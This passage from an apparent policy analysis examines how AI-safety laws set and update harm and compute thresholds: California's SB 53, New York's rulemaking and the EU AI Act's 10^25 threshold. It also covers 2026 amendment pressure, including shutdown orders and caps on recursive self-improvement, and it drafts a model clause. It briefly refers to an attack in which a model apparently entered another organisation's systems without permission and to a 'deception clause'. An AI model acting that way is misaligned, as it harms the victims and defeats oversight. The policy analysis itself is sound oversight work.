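The list leaves out the $1 billion and 50-person figures, and the Legislature has no duty to respond to any of the advice. In SB 53's findings, which the AGORA database of AI laws reproduces, legislators accept that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed. However, the law doesn't require anyone to monitor whether that has happened.

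California came close to stronger arrangements several times. In 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed letting a new state body update the compute definition in SB 1047, starting in 2027. According to Arnold and Bernardo, the only updating mechanism left in the final draft was an adjustment for inflation. SB 53 does not include that adjustment.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation. In September 2025, legislators replaced this power with yearly advice from the department to address opponents' concerns. There was a fair argument against giving the power to the attorney general, who also brings the lawsuits, but legislators could have given it to an independent agency instead. The power would have covered only the definition of a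 developer, so the harm figures would have been fixed under either version.

New York's office has no express power to change the numbers, but its power to write rules may let it considerably change how they apply. A rule that defined "incident" to include linked attacks, or set out how developers must estimate other people's losses, would change which events pass $1 billion without changing the figure itself.

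The European Commission has the widest power, because it can amend the 10^25 compute threshold itself. The AI Act directs it to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, taking account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The European Parliament and the Council have three months to object to an amendment, or six if they extend the period. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used this power, although a given ability probably takes many times less compute than it did when the Act became law in 2024. One reason may be that it can already add or exempt individual models, so it has less need to change the threshold.

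### The pressure to amend in 2026

The Hugging Face attack in July started a push to change SB 53 that did not depend on these review duties. In August OpenAI asked California to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed SB 53 a year earlier (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Lobbying can therefore push a threshold in either direction, and a company's position can reverse after a single incident.

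Governor Newsom followed in September by ordering state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. According to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026), the order revived the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous models, which was in the bill he vetoed in 2024. He also convened four outside experts to recommend changes to the state's laws.

The resulting plan appeared on November 18. As the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises it, the state would:

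- set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- expand incident reporting;
- be able to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency;
- be able to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

Expanded reporting bears most directly on the harm trigger, but the governor's summary gives no new figure for deaths or damage. Standards for every AI company would make the 10^26 threshold matter less. A cap on self-improvement would need its own threshold, and its drafters would have to choose a baseline, as Anthropic did for "twice as fast".

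Advice from outside government supports the same approach to reporting. In a Carnegie Endowment report published eight days before the plan, Singer and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench bad policy, while waiting leaves people exposed. They therefore want SB 53 to generate evidence first. A $1 billion threshold works against that aim.

None of this has changed the law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If a bill followed the same schedule as SB 53, which passed in September and took effect in January, it would take effect in January 2028, about 18 months after the attack, unless two thirds of each house voted to make it effective immediately.

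### A model clause

The clause below is for a harm trigger like California's. X is the damage threshold, which legislators should initially set at a level they can defend. "The Office" is the agency that receives reports.

> The damage threshold is X dollars through 2028. For each later year, the Office shall multiply X by the Consumer Price Index for the latest complete calendar year, divide by the index for 2026, and publish the result and the calculation by November 30. If the index ends, the Office shall within six months choose another public index and join it to the old one at a year that both cover. Every two years, the Office shall review the damage threshold, the casualty threshold and the counting rules, and publish its findings. By rule, it may as much as double or halve either threshold to better detect serious harm from AI, but it may not raise a threshold only because reports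 have increased. For one year after it raises a threshold, developers shall continue to report under the old one. If the Office learns of an event in which a model contributed to serious harm, or entered another organisation's systems without permission, and no developer had to report it, the Office shall publish within 90 days which part of the trigger excluded the event. It may change that part for up to one year while it considers a permanent rule.

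Indexing corrects for inflation, which needs no debate. It applies only to dollar amounts, since inflation does not affect a count of people. Calculating every adjustment from 2026 keeps an error in one year from carrying into the next, as it can under the railroad method. The six-month limit prevents a repeat of the four-year freeze at $6,700. If X is $100 million and inflation is 3%, the threshold would be about $134 million after ten adjustments.

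The review covers changes that no price index measures, such as wider use of AI or new kinds of loss. It covers every part of the trigger because a counting rule can move the effective threshold as much as the number can. Arnold and Bernardo recommend a stated purpose and a limited range of options, so that companies can plan and legislators need not fear an agency remaking the law. However, because each review can at most double or halve the threshold, an Office that started from $1 billion would need four reviews, or eight years, to get down to $100 million.

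The ban on raising a threshold merely because reports have increased keeps the Office's statistics from hiding a rise in serious incidents. If serious incidents doubled and the Office doubled the threshold to keep its workload steady, the statistics would show no change. An overloaded Office could instead shorten the form or ask the legislature for more staff. The year of reporting under the old threshold gives analysts the overlapping data they need to join the old and new series.

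The review after a missed incident exists because an AI trigger can fail suddenly, between scheduled reviews. If this requirement had been in force in July 2026, the Office would have had to explain by the end of October why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable, and so take a public position on the deception clause. State officials did not take one at the August hearing.

An agency making a temporary change may overreact to one vivid event. The one-year limit contains that risk, and the old trigger returns when the year ends, so the duty to report never lapses. It is harder to make sure the Office hears of the event, because developers have no duty to report events that the trigger leaves out. Victims such as Hugging Face would often know first, so the Office should ask them, as well as insurers and police.
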